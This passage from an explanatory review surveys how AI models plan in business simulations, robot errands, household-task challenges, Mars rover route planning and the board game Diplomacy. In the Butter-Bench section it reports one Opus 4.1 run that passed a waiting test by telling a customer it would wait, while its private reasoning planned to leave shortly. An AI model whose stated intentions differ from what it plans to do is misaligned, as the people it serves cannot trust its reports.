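Chen and colleagues estimate that a company could in principle finish with about $2.2 billion, and they take this as evidence that the test is far from solved. The estimate assumes that customers in all 26 groups sign up and keep paying, then multiplies the resulting $4.5 billion by 0.49 to allow for delays, lost deals and cancellations. They describe it as approximate and do not claim that anyone has carried out such a strategy. No agent could carry it out as written, because targeted development alone averages about $850,000 a day, which would use up the starting cash on the second day, weeks before the first renewals. The rule-based program is a more useful target because it actually ran.

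### What the strongest runs had in common

The three successful runs differed in how long they kept their customers. Opus 4.8 attracted many customers early but had none by the middle of the run. GPT-5.6 Sol grew even faster, then gradually shrank to zero customers by day 420. Fable 5 kept a smaller number of customers, mostly from one group, into the final week.

A company with no customers can do well on this test because only cash counts. Letting customers go near the end can even be sensible, since a customer who leaves on day 420 would have made at most three more payments. Opus 4.8's collapse is harder to defend because it left the company with little or no income for much of the run. Chen and colleagues say Opus 4.8 explored widely at first and became passive once it had built up some cash, while Fable 5 kept changing its plan until late in the run. Opus 4.7 began waiting and saving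 cash much earlier.

Both stronger Claude models wrote programs to estimate what they couldn't see. On day 231, Opus 4.8 grouped its customers by plan and by when they had joined, then compared how many cancelled when their bills came due. Among customers who had joined in the first 70 days, 71.3% of those on plan A had left, compared with 2.9% of those on plan B. All 10,613 plan A customers it labelled "marginal" had left. It then used these rates to forecast the next week's income. On day 469, Fable 5's program predicted a final balance of $12.60 million in its central case, and the run ended with $12.63 million. This was an easy forecast because the company already had $12.59 million.

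Chen and colleagues looked for the skills that went with success by comparing two stronger models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, with three weak ones, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20. The stronger models put more than 20% of their advertising money into the best channel for each group, while the weak ones did worse than random guessing. The stronger models' early forecasts of cash four weeks ahead were also much more accurate. They used the word "if" more often in their notes, which the researchers treat as a sign of planning for different outcomes.

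Forecasting four weeks ahead is the most direct of the three measures of foresight, because decisions take about that long to affect the bank balance. Counting uses of "if" is a crude measure, since an agent can write down many possibilities and act on none. All three measures also come from five models chosen from near the top and bottom of the table, and models that far apart probably differ on almost any skill. The five don't include GPT-5.6 Sol, which came second.

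How the models spent their development money is more informative because we can see from the simulator's rules why it matters. When the rival launches a product, customers' expectations rise by a random amount, or by 20% to 50% of the agent's own general improvements if that is larger. General improvements therefore partly cancel themselves out. The rival catches up more slowly with improvements aimed at one customer group. Fable 5 spent 88% of its development money on these targeted improvements, Opus 4.8 51%, Qwen 3.7 Max 25%, GLM 5.1 19% and Grok 4.20 11%. The winning rule-based program spent 97%.

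An agent that anticipates the rival's response is doing a simple kind of social planning, but it doesn't need theory of mind because the rival follows a formula and has no beliefs or aims.

### A start-up with unreliable clients

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on running a different kind of company for a simulated year. This start-up has $200,000, eight employees it can't replace and a choice of contracts from six clients. Each contract has a fee, a deadline and an amount of work. Finishing on time builds trust with the client, which can cut the work on later contracts by up to half. It also slightly reduces trust with every other client, so it is better to concentrate on a few.

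Every employee who works on a completed contract gets a raise of about 1%. If everyone worked on 100 completed contracts, the payroll would at least double. Small contracts that were profitable in January can therefore lose money by autumn. About a third of the clients are dishonest and multiply the amount of work by three or more once the agent has accepted the contract. Their fees are competitive, so an agent that greedily takes the best-paid contract keeps choosing them. Missing a deadline costs 35% of the advertised fee.

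Each model had three runs, each with a different seed. Three models consistently finished above $200,000, and two more made a profit on average. The table has the top three and three others whose mistakes He and colleagues analysed:

| Model | Average final funds | Bankrupt runs | Notes written per 100 turns | Contracts running at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1.27 million | 0 of 3 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
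| GLM-5 | $1.21 million | 0 of 3 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | over $1 million | 0 of 3 | 10.6 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $394,000 | 0 of 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $103,000 | 2 of 3 | 4.6 | 7.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | $14,000 | 2 of 3 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

The agent sees only its last 20 turns and a page of notes it can rewrite at any time. He et al. call the use of these notes the strongest predictor of success. Across all 12 models, the rank correlation between notes written and final funds is about 0.66, calculated from their table. Sonnet 4.6 is the obvious exception because it wrote more notes than GLM-5 but lost money.

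The content of the agents' notes also mattered. Opus 4.6 rewrote its notes about 34 times a run. It first recorded how the simulation behaved, then rules for handling contracts, and by about turn 25 a list of clients to avoid. In two-thirds of all runs, the agent never listed any clients to avoid, and half the models accepted contracts from dishonest clients more often than if they had chosen at random. The top three models accepted these contracts about a quarter as often as the next best model. Failing to spot dishonest clients accounted for 47% of bankruptcies.

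Careful models may both write more notes and make better decisions. Turning the notes off would show how much they help, but He and colleagues varied only how many past turns the agent could see. Of the four models they tested this way, three did best with 30 turns and GPT-5.4 did best with 20, and all four got worse beyond that. As in the original vending-machine test, a longer memory didn't reliably help, and each setting had only a few runs.

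Agents didn't always follow the good rules they wrote down. On turn 7 of one run, Sonnet 4.6 noted the correct formula for checking whether its staff could meet a deadline, and a rule to do one task at a time. On the next turn it accepted four contracts without inspecting any of them. He et al. call this a gap between reasoning and execution. Grok 4.20 noted that its cash was running out, then took a contract from a client it had never satisfied, with six days of money left. Even Opus 4.6 once accepted work from a client on its own list of clients to avoid.

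Sonnet 4.6 broke its own rule and took on too many contracts at once. He et al. call this over-parallelization and list it among the ways leading models fail. Under the simulator's default settings, the average contract needs 900 units of work and has a deadline of seven days. Eight average employees together complete about 320 units a day, so they can finish one contract in under three working days. If they split their time across seven contracts, all seven finish after about 20 working days, far past the deadline. An agent that accepts the same seven contracts one by one can meet every deadline, because the seven days start only when it accepts a contract. If a dishonest client triples a contract to 2,700 units, the work takes more than eight working days even with all eight employees on it, so it also misses the deadline.

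Sonnet 4.6 averaged 7.2 contracts at once, with a peak of 16. Of its 17 failed contracts in the run that He and colleagues describe, 41% would have succeeded with all eight employees assigned. This was partly because it took one of its instructions too far. The instructions for every agent included the sentence "Run multiple tasks concurrently when possible." They also explained that employees split their time between active tasks, so the agent could have seen that this advice was often bad. Opus 4.6 learned from its results to limit how many tasks it ran at once.

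### Why the two tests rank models differently

Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 don't appear in the CEO-Bench results, which came out three months later and mostly cover newer models. Only three models took both tests:

| Model | YC-Bench, average of three runs | CEO-Bench, best of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | $394,000, never bankrupt | Bankrupt in all three |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $103,000, bankrupt twice | $38,166, bankrupt once |
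| Grok 4.20 | $14,000, bankrupt twice | Bankrupt in all three |

Gemini 3 Flash did better than Sonnet 4.6 at the start-up and worse at the software company. Its behaviour at the start-up suggests why. Every turn it accepted a contract, assigned all eight employees, started the work and moved the clock forward. It rarely inspected anything, and it lost all 12 dishonest contracts it accepted. But the routine kept the whole staff on roughly one contract at a time, which is close to the best way to run that company, and income from the honest contracts covered the failures.

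Such a routine works at the YC-Bench start-up because paid work is available from the first day and most contracts succeed or fail within about a week. NovaMind has no work waiting, so its agent has to decide which customers to look for and what to charge them, then spend money for weeks before it learns whether it was right. A routine can succeed there too, as the winning program did, but only after someone has found the right group of customers and the right level of spending. YC-Bench also gives the agent exact figures for the work in each contract and the speed of each employee, and mainly hides which clients are dishonest. In CEO-Bench, the agent has to estimate almost everything about its customers.

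The two scores also treat risk differently. YC-Bench averages three runs, so a bankruptcy lowers a model's score. CEO-Bench ranks models by their best run, so a model whose gamble succeeds in one of three runs can rank near the top. GPT-5.6 Sol is second by that measure but would be eleventh of 16 by average days survived. Qwen 3.7 Max never went bankrupt and is fourth, although it lost almost two-thirds of its money even in its best run.

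## Robots doing errands and household tasks

A robot's commands have to work on physical objects, which can slip, roll and block each other. The simulated companies, by contrast, carried out every valid order exactly, so an agent that called a tool to rent a server always got the server.

A robot's plan can pass every logical check and still fail. In a formal puzzle, a robot may pick up a cup if its hand is empty and nothing is on top of the cup. A plan checker looks only at those facts, so it accepts the step even if the cup is at the back of a shelf where the arm doesn't fit. Sometimes the missing fact is about the robot itself. When Andon Labs put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot, the models tried to take it down stairs. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) report that the models began to avoid stairs once the researchers told them that the robot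 had wheels. However, nobody can list every such limit in advance.

### Finding a path for the arm

A configuration is a list of numbers that specifies where every part of a robot is. For an arm with two joints, the list is two angles, and the set of all possible lists, called the configuration space, is a flat map with one angle on each axis. The position of the whole arm is a single point on this map, and an obstacle in the room is a forbidden region containing every pair of angles at which some part of the arm would touch it.

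Motion planning means finding a route for that point. If C is the set of configurations without collisions, the planner needs a continuous path q(t) with

q(0) = start, q(1) = goal, and q(t) in C for every t from 0 to 1.

The space of possible configurations gets large quickly. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin et al., 2026) describes a robot with a base that can move and turn on the floor (three numbers), four torso joints and two arms with seven joints each. Its configuration takes 21 numbers to specify, not counting the grippers, and trying ten values for each would give 10²¹ configurations. Many motion planners therefore sample configurations at random, discard those that collide and connect the rest. This can find a path but usually can't prove that none exists, so the planner stops after a time limit if it hasn't found one.

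In task and motion planning, a solution is a sequence of discrete actions, plus a grasp, a placement and a collision-free path for each. The action sequence and the motions can't be planned separately, because moving an object changes which paths are collision-free, and an object in the gripper counts as part of the robot.

Suppose a one-armed robot has to clear a shelf by putting a cup on a tray and a box in an open cupboard. The shelf is 40 cm wide, with a wall at each end and another shelf close above. The box is 26 cm wide and stands in the middle, in front of the cup. The gripper is 12 cm wide.

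1. The task planner sees that either order works, with four actions each way. It tries the cup first.
2. The motion planner samples ways to grasp the cup and looks for a path to each. The gaps beside the box are only 7 cm wide, so every path collides.
3. It reports that the box blocks the cup, and the task planner adds a precondition, that the box must move before the robot can grasp the cup.
4. The new plan is to pick up the box, put it in the cupboard, pick up the cup and put it on the tray.
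5. The motion planner checks all four movements, now with the box in the cupboard from the second step on, and finds a path for each.

Both orders were logically possible, but a difference of a few centimetres made one of them physically impossible. If the cupboard is full, the robot has to put the box down somewhere else, and using the tray would leave nowhere to put the cup. The robot could instead save an action by pushing the box against one wall, which opens a 14 cm gap on the other side.

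Both parts of this problem occur in real systems. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), 45% of the failures in a tool-hanging task came from the planner refusing to proceed, and in three out of five of those it had rejected every candidate grasp. *CLARO* (2026) tests an agent that picks objects out of clutter. In three of 100 episodes, the agent failed because of a poor strategy, such as pushing objects that weren't in the way instead of the one that was.

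### A language model in charge, or a single network

Robot builders divide the work in two main ways. In the first, a language model, which Sharrock and colleagues call an orchestrator, reads the request, looks at the scene and chooses a step such as "pick up the cup". A separate controller, the executor, moves the motors. It can be a motion planner or a learned skill.

Giving each part of the system its own job makes failures easier to trace, but moving from one skill to the next is difficult. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye et al., 2026) cites a study in which a robot completed one skill but wasn't in a position to start the next. For example, a robot might pick up a jug but hold it in a way that makes pouring impossible.

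The second design is a vision-language-action model, or VLA, which maps images and an instruction directly to movement. Developers start with a model that already handles images and text, then train it on recordings of people operating a robot. A VLA doesn't have to write out a list of steps, and it doesn't search for a path. An orchestrator can also use a VLA as its executor, which combines the two designs.

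A widely used VLA is π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence. It produces movements by starting from random numbers and correcting them. In training, the program mixes a demonstrated movement a with random noise ε:

x = tε + (1 − t)a,

where t = 1 gives pure noise and t = 0 gives the demonstrated movement. From x, t and the camera images, the network learns to predict ε − a, the direction from the movement to the noise. To act, it begins with pure noise and takes small steps in the opposite direction. This helps when there are several good ways to move. If half the demonstrators steered left around a table and half steered right, a network that learned their average would drive into the table, whereas one that starts from noise can end up on either route.

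*Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025) describes a system based on π0.5 that predicts 30 movements at a time for a robot that acts 30 times a second. The system therefore plans its movements one second ahead, in household tasks that take 6.6 minutes on average.

That is a problem when similar views require different actions. A robot lifting a radio at the start of a task sees almost the same image as when it puts the radio back at the end. Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak divided each task into 5 to 15 stages and trained the network to estimate the current one. The system moves to the next stage only when two of its last three estimates agree. The order of the stages comes from the demonstrations, so the robot only has to estimate how far it has got. They also replaced the vision-language-action model's written instructions with a learned code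 for each task, so the model no longer uses language.

### Passing the butter

Butter-Bench tests the orchestrator by itself. Its robot, a TurtleBot 4, has wheels, a camera, a laser scanner and a tray, but no arms. The language model drives, turns, takes photographs, reads a map, sends the robot to map coordinates and exchanges messages with people on Slack. The robot's own software avoids obstacles. Since the robot never has to grasp anything, Sharrock and colleagues can attribute most failures to the language model's decisions.

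One study split the errand "pass the butter" into five subtasks and also tested the whole errand. Each of six models attempted every subtask and the whole errand five times. Three people who knew neither the tasks nor the building operated the robot with the same tools as the models.

| Test | What the robot has to do | Average of six models | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Find the packages near the exit | 63% | 100% | 100% |
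| Infer | Say which package probably contains butter | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| Absence | Notice that the customer has left their desk, then ask or look elsewhere | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait | Stay until the customer has taken the butter | 10% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan | Reach the kitchen in moves of at most 4 metres | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Whole errand | Collect the butter in the kitchen, deliver it and return to the charger | 27% | 40% | 100% |

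Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 40% over the six tests, Claude Opus 4.1 37%, GPT-5 30%, Gemini ER 1.5 27%, Grok 4 23% and Llama 4 Maverick 7%. People averaged 95%. Each model had only five runs per test, so the order of the leading models could easily be luck, but the gap between the models and people is too large for that, since the models succeeded in only 49 of 180 runs.

The whole-errand test is easier than it sounds, because its pass criteria don't cover a missing customer and the 4-metre limit doesn't apply. This helps explain how Grok 4 completed two of five whole errands even though it failed every run of Absence, Wait and Plan.

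In the Plan test, the model has to choose intermediate points on a map as subgoals. The models kept picking points on a straight line to the kitchen, even though there were walls in the way. Opus 4.1 scored much higher, at 60%, but Sharrock and colleagues attribute this to luck, because after repeated failures the robot sometimes drifted around a corner and ended up within 4 metres of the kitchen.

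Models also lost track of which way the robot was facing. In one run of the Infer test, Opus 4.1 had already noticed the right bag and tried to get a closer look. It turned 45 degrees right, concluded that it had gone too far, and turned 90 degrees left twice, ending up 135 degrees from its original direction. It then wrote that it was lost and went back to base. Sharrock and colleagues count this as a failure, although they point out that gathering more information before answering is usually sensible.

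The waiting failures were simpler. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and drove back to its charger six seconds later, before the customer had replied. That reply was the only way to know whether the delivery had worked. One of Opus 4.1's runs passed because the model told the customer that it would leave once he had taken the butter. In its private reasoning, however, it planned to "wait a brief moment and then head to the dock", so the pass may be partly due to the wording of the message. The human score on this test is also uncertain, since it comes from three people and another passage in the paper puts human success on tasks that need confirmation at 50%.

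Sharrock and colleagues interpret the zero on the Absence test as a failure to notice social cues. The failure also resembles one in the early vending-machine runs, where agents assumed that a delivery had arrived because an email had given that date. Here the map showed the customer's desk, and the models assumed the customer was there without checking the camera. Noticing an empty chair doesn't take much theory of mind, although deciding what to do about it takes a little more.

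Training for robot work didn't obviously help. Google fine-tuned Gemini ER 1.5 for reasoning about physical space, yet it scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro. It failed three of its five whole errands because it asked too many questions, despite instructions not to.

All these scores date from October 2025, and navigation, at least, has probably improved since then. The Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 92% of runs on a test of following route directions and 82% on a test of finding objects in buildings, though it took long detours while searching. Those tests differ from the Plan test and don't require the robot to wait for anyone.

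### Six minutes of housework

The BEHAVIOR Challenge, run from Stanford University, covers what Butter-Bench leaves out by having a simulated two-armed robot complete household tasks, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal, in realistic houses. For each task, entrants get 200 recordings of people doing it by remote control. The *Challenge Leaderboard* ranks entrants by Q-score, the average share of a task's goal conditions that the robot satisfies. A robot that puts away three of four plates gets 0.75 for that task.

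| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 50 | 100 |
| Average human time per task | 6.6 minutes | 5.9 minutes |
| Time limit, compared with human average | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| Winner's Q-score | 0.260 | 0.683 |
| Winner's fully completed tasks | 12.4% | 48.2% |
| Runner-up's Q-score | 0.251 | 0.615 |
| Runner-up's fully completed tasks | 11.4% | 41.2% |

In 2025 the longest tasks took people 14 minutes on average. Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, a small independent team, won that year. The 2026 winner, The North Star, had come fourth in 2025 with a score of 0.120.

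Easier new tasks don't fully explain the improvement. When He and colleagues, the 2026 runners-up, tested their own system on the 50 original tasks, it scored 0.588 and completed 38.1%, although it had less time per task than the 2025 winner. Failed runs also got further. The winner's average failed run met about 16% of its goal conditions in 2025 and 39% in 2026, calculated by removing the full successes from each winner's Q-score.

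He and colleagues built on Cosmos 3, a "world action model", which predicts the next few seconds of video together with the robot's movements. This lookahead covers about two seconds of movement. The system generates five candidate movements and uses their average or the most typical one, rather than choosing the one with the best predicted result, as a planner would.

Although these tasks are long, they mostly don't require strategic planning. Every test task also appears in the training recordings, and the main difference is where the objects and the robot start. The robot can learn the order of the steps from 200 examples, much as an agent can solve a large Blocksworld puzzle by following a recipe. But even a modest change can make the robot fail. The 2026 system of Larchenko and colleagues scored zero on cooking bacon, while their 2025 system had scored 0.757. In seven of the ten test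 runs, the tray of bacon was on a fridge shelf about 41 cm lower than in any of the recordings. The lower shelf probably isn't the full explanation, since the other three runs also scored zero.

The recordings also contain almost no mistakes. They gave the robot hardly any examples of reopening its gripper after a missed grasp, so it tended to get stuck when it missed. The 2025 winners added a rule that opened the gripper whenever it closed fully at a stage where that never happened in the recordings. They estimate that this roughly doubled the success rate in selected tasks where missed grasps were common. As in the earlier arithmetic on error repair, the robot did better by recovering from mistakes, without planning any further ahead.

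### Which part fails

Several teams have sorted their robots' failures by cause. The 2025 winners labelled failures in 15 of the 50 tasks and attributed about a third to clumsiness in picking up or releasing objects. A year later, Larchenko and colleagues compared their old and new systems on ten tasks. Two other papers examined different designs: *TiPToP* (2026) combines a vision-language model with a task-and-motion planner, and *Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve* (2026) describes Orchestra, a system that breaks tasks into subtasks for a real robot.

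| System | Failures | Planning | Grasping, placing or moving | Perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larchenko and colleagues, 2025 system | about 80 | 16% | 50% | no figure |
| Larchenko and colleagues, 2026 system | about 64 | 10% | 57% | no figure |
| *TiPToP* | 55 | 9% | 56% | 35% |
| Orchestra | 65 | 2% | 88% | 5% |

In the first two rows, "planning" failures are steps done in the wrong order, and the percentages assume ten runs of each task. Most of the other failures in those rows have labels such as "seemingly random behaviour". TiPToP's planning failures occurred when the planner ran out of time. For Orchestra, a further 6% came from misjudging how far the task had progressed.

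By these figures, robots fail far more often at handling objects than at planning. Another result from He and colleagues supports this. The success rate rises from about 41% to 79.5% if they count the best result their systems ever achieved on each test run. Although picking the best of many attempts makes any system look better, the increase suggests that the robot can do most of the tasks, but not reliably.

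The planning column is hard to interpret, though. Labelling is subjective, as the 2025 winners, Robot Learning Collective, say on their project page, *Winning BEHAVIOR 1K Challenge*. Some of the ordering errors also weren't really planning errors. The recordings often ran on after the task was finished, and the 2025 system learned from them to stop early. Ordering errors fell by about half after the team trimmed the recordings and improved the stages, but the team didn't test the two changes separately.

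Early failures also hide later ones. A robot that drops the box never reaches the step of choosing where to put the cup. Between 2025 and 2026, fewer runs ended in a fall or a wrong step, so more runs reached the difficult grasps and failed there.

Planning looks much weaker when the robot has no demonstration of the task to follow. *When Robots Do the Chores* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests planning for long household tasks given as free-form requests. The best systems, built on models such as GPT-5, met 59% of the goals but completed only 16% of the tasks. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, requests that stated only a need, such as making breakfast before the resident leaves. The model focused on the object in the robot's hand and lost track of the rest of the home, including the robot's own arm and things it had changed. The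 evidence comes from two episodes, but the behaviour is close to a greedy policy.

### GPT-6 Astra with two arms

Planning errors and physical errors are also harder to tell apart than the labels suggest. For example, a robot may fumble a knife because it chose to grasp it by the blade. In the 2026 challenge, Larchenko and colleagues found that changing the decision-maker made a large difference on tasks their learned system could hardly do.

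GPT-6 Astra was given 14 tasks and three tools for operating a robot. The first tool returned camera images and the robot's state, and the second gave the 3D position of the point shown at each pixel. The third sent one goal, such as a gripper position, to an ordinary controller, which moved the robot toward it and reported whether the robot had arrived or stalled. The learned system, a vision-language-action model (VLA), took over the rest of a run only if the agent itself broke down, for example after three consecutive timeouts or when it reached its cost limit.

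Astra first practised each task in scenes that the test didn't use. It listed the hard parts, saved the simulation just before one of them and tried that part. After several failures, it compared its movements with those in the human recordings, restored the scene and tried again. It wrote down what worked, and the researchers froze its notes and the whole conversation. Every test run started from a copy of these, but Astra could no longer save or restore the simulation.

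Astra's average Q-score on the 14 tasks was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the learned system. For installing smoke detectors, the scores were 1.0 and 0.10. The learned system had trained on about 1,950 hours of demonstrations, so a shortage of examples can't easily explain its failures. Choosing where to grip, checking the result and trying something else are all tactical planning, and they seem to be why Astra succeeded at tasks that had seemed to depend on dexterity.

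The comparison favours Astra in several ways. The researchers chose tasks on which the learned system was weak, and on which Astra had either done better in trials or could hardly do worse. They also ran the evaluation themselves. Astra could measure distances with a depth camera, whereas an earlier version that estimated positions from ordinary images missed its grasps by centimetres. Larchenko and colleagues say that improving the tools helped more than rewording the prompts.

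The simulation also stopped while Astra was thinking, whereas milk on a real stove would keep heating. A typical run took 38 minutes, about 17 times as long as the simulated events, and cost tens of dollars. Astra still had trouble with pouring and with placing things precisely, and it sometimes repeated actions without making progress when a task looked finished but wasn't.

Mixing the two systems, so that the learned system stayed in control and Astra took over briefly when it got stuck, worked less well. Larchenko and colleagues found no gain they could credit to Astra. On two tasks that involved attaching parts, control returned after each rescue to the learned system, which couldn't do the precise step, and the score stayed at zero.

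He and colleagues mention a broader test in which another group prepared Astra with knowledge drawn from the demonstrations and ran it once on each of the 100 tasks. Astra completed 37%, not far below the second-placed entry's 41.2%. Preparation and testing used more than 70 million tokens and 400 minutes per task.

### Waypoints on Mars

Slow planning is only a small drawback for a robot on Mars, because nobody could steer it live anyway. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains that a signal from Earth takes about twenty minutes to arrive. In December 2025, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had Claude plan routes for the Perseverance rover, a job that people normally do.

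Claude produced a list of waypoints, the fixed locations where the rover takes up a new set of instructions. According to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, the models worked from the same images and data that human planners use. Anthropic says Claude also wrote the commands.

*NASA Confirms Perseverance's First AI-Planned Drives on Mars*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that engineers reviewed the route and made minor edits. They then ran it through a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending the commands. The simulation checks a physical plan much as a checking program checks a formal one, but it has to get the slopes and the rover's behaviour right as well as the logic.

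The same summary says the rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence just drove NASA's robotic rover on Mars* gives the same distance for the second drive. Anthropic describes the path as about 400 metres long. *Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the second drive took two and a half hours, which works out at about 1.6 metres a minute.

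Claude did much the same job as the models in Butter-Bench's Plan test, choosing points on a map with a clear path between them. For the Mars drives, it had detailed images of the ground, and engineers corrected its route before the rover moved, so the drives are evidence of how the model and the engineers perform together. Two drives are also too few to estimate how often such a plan would fail. The rocks were still where the images showed them when the rover arrived, so the drives didn't test whether the plan could handle a change like the customer leaving his desk.

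## Negotiation and war in the board game Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game with no dice and no hidden pieces, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from what the other players intend. Seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. They compete for 34 supply centres, the territories that sustain armies and fleets, and a player who controls 18 wins.

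Each turn, the players first negotiate privately in pairs. Then everyone writes one order for each of their units, and all the orders take effect at once. Units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended territory fails unless another unit supports it. The supporting unit can belong to another player, and much of the negotiation is about getting that support, though the rules don't require players to keep their promises.

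Suppose France wants Belgium and needs an English fleet to support the attack. If France keeps its word, the deal is worth 1 point to England. If France attacks England instead, England loses 3 points, and refusing to help is worth 0. Let p be the probability, in England's view, that France will attack. Helping is then worth

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 3 = 1 − 4p,

so England helps only if p is below 25%. The same French order succeeds or fails depending on what England believes about France. France therefore has to look ahead to England's belief as well as to the board, and it can change that belief with its messages or by moving its fleets somewhere harmless. England also knows that a treacherous France would send the same friendly messages.

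A program doesn't learn what people will believe by playing against copies of itself, a method called self-play. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) explains that in a two-player game with a winner and a loser, certain kinds of self-play lead to a strategy that nobody can beat on average. But when players have to cooperate, self-play can lead to conventions that people don't share. One self-play program was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy but did poorly in games with several people.

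### How Cicero chose its orders and messages

Bakhtin and colleagues, a team at Meta, built Cicero to negotiate with people in ordinary English. It learned from 125,261 games played on the site webDiplomacy.net, of which 40,408 came with the players' messages, about 12.9 million in all. Its language model had 2.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by today's standards, and did none of the strategic planning. On each turn, Cicero worked as follows:

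1. *Predict the other players' orders.* A model trained to imitate people reads the board and the talks, and estimates how often a person in each position would give each set of orders. Cicero then adjusts these estimates for how much each set would benefit the player giving it.
2. *Choose its own orders.* Cicero picks the orders that do best against those predictions, with a slight preference for what people would do.
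3. *Form an intent.* For each person it might write to, Cicero combines its own planned orders with orders it would like the other player to give. It considers only orders that the other player is reasonably likely to accept, and takes the ones best for itself.
4. *Write a message.* The language model writes something that fits the intent, such as a request for support into Bulgaria.
5. *Filter the message.* Other programs reject messages that are nonsensical, contradict the intent or would damage Cicero's position.

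Cicero replanned every time it sent or received a message and played its latest plan at the end of the turn. It also kept track of what each player knew. For example, when it arranged an attack with an ally, it predicted the victim's orders without assuming that the victim knew about the attack.

In one example from Bakhtin and colleagues, Cicero plays France and offers England a truce, and its moves depend on England's reply. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an English retreat with 85% probability, withdraws its own fleet and starts moving its armies away from the coast. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts an attack with about 90% probability and attacks first. If England agrees on condition that France also leaves Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies in place, because leaving both places would make it too vulnerable.

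To learn the fourth step, the language model needed examples of messages paired with intents, but the recorded games contained only messages and orders. A player's final orders were a poor guide to intent, since the player might have lied or changed their mind. The team therefore trained another model on exchanges that looked truthful and used it to label every message with the orders it implied. The labels matched the messages 97% of the time on a small test, compared with 77% for a simpler method. Experts then judged messages written in 126 situations and found 93% consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 76% for a language model that saw neither the plan nor the board.

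One set of filters caught 83% of nonsense messages. The filter for contradictions caught only 65% of contradictory messages, and discarded 24% of everything Cicero wrote in the process. The last filter, the most interesting as an example of planning, calculated how each possible message would change the other players' predicted orders and dropped those that would hurt Cicero's plan. This is lookahead through another player's beliefs, as in the Belgian example. Experts preferred the messages this filter kept to the ones it dropped only 62% of the time.

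### Planning anchored to human play

The first step depends on a compromise between two ways of predicting people. Pure imitation copies their habits, including their mistakes, and goes wrong in unfamiliar positions. Pure calculation assumes that everyone finds the best move. Cicero combined them in what its designers call piKL, which predicts that a player gives order a with probability

P(a) ∝ h(a) × exp(v(a)/λ).

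Here h(a) is how often people give order a in such a position, v(a) is its expected value to the player, and λ sets the strength of the anchor to human habits. The symbol ∝ means the results must still be scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose a player has two possible orders. People choose the first, worth 1, 80% of the time and the second, worth 2, 20% of the time. With λ = 1, the first gets a weight of 0.8 × e¹ = 2.17 and the second 0.2 × e² = 1.48, which give probabilities of about 60% and 40%. With λ = 0.25, the exponents become 4 and 8, and the second order's probability rises to about 93%.

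| λ | Common order, worth 1 | Rarer order, worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% | 22% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 7% | 93% |

The two are equally likely at λ = 0.72. In a real game, the value of an order also depends on what everyone else does, so the program applies the rule to all the players, recalculates the values and repeats until the predictions settle.

For its own moves, Cicero instead chose the single order with the highest v(a) + λ ln h(a), with λ set to only 0.003. In the example, the common order scores 0.999 and the rarer one 1.995, so Cicero plays the rarer one. With λ this small, human habit did little more than break near-ties between Cicero's own options, though it mattered a good deal when Cicero predicted other players' moves.

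The method came from *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), an earlier study without negotiation, in which a program with λ = 0.1 predicted human moves as well as pure imitation did and scored much higher. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a later tournament, also without messages, in which two agents using a version of the method finished first and third in the ratings after 200 games with 62 people.

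Cicero explicitly planned only the current turn. A value function, trained through self-play that stayed close to how humans play, estimated how well the rest of the game would go from the resulting position. As with AlphaStar, most of the foresight had to come from training.

### Whether Cicero won by talking

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league whose players hadn't been told they were facing a machine. It averaged 25.8% of the score, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. An equal share would be about 14%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. The league allowed only five minutes of negotiation per turn, which probably helped Cicero, because people in a hurry also write clumsy messages.

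That result doesn't show how much the messages contributed. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate strategy from communication. They first ran 180 games between copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The three sent normal messages in some games, messages reduced to game actions in others, and random messages from old games in the rest.

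The best kind of message added only 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. This is good evidence that Cicero could do well without talking, but weaker evidence about games with people, because copies of one program can already predict each other fairly well and so may have little to gain from conversation.

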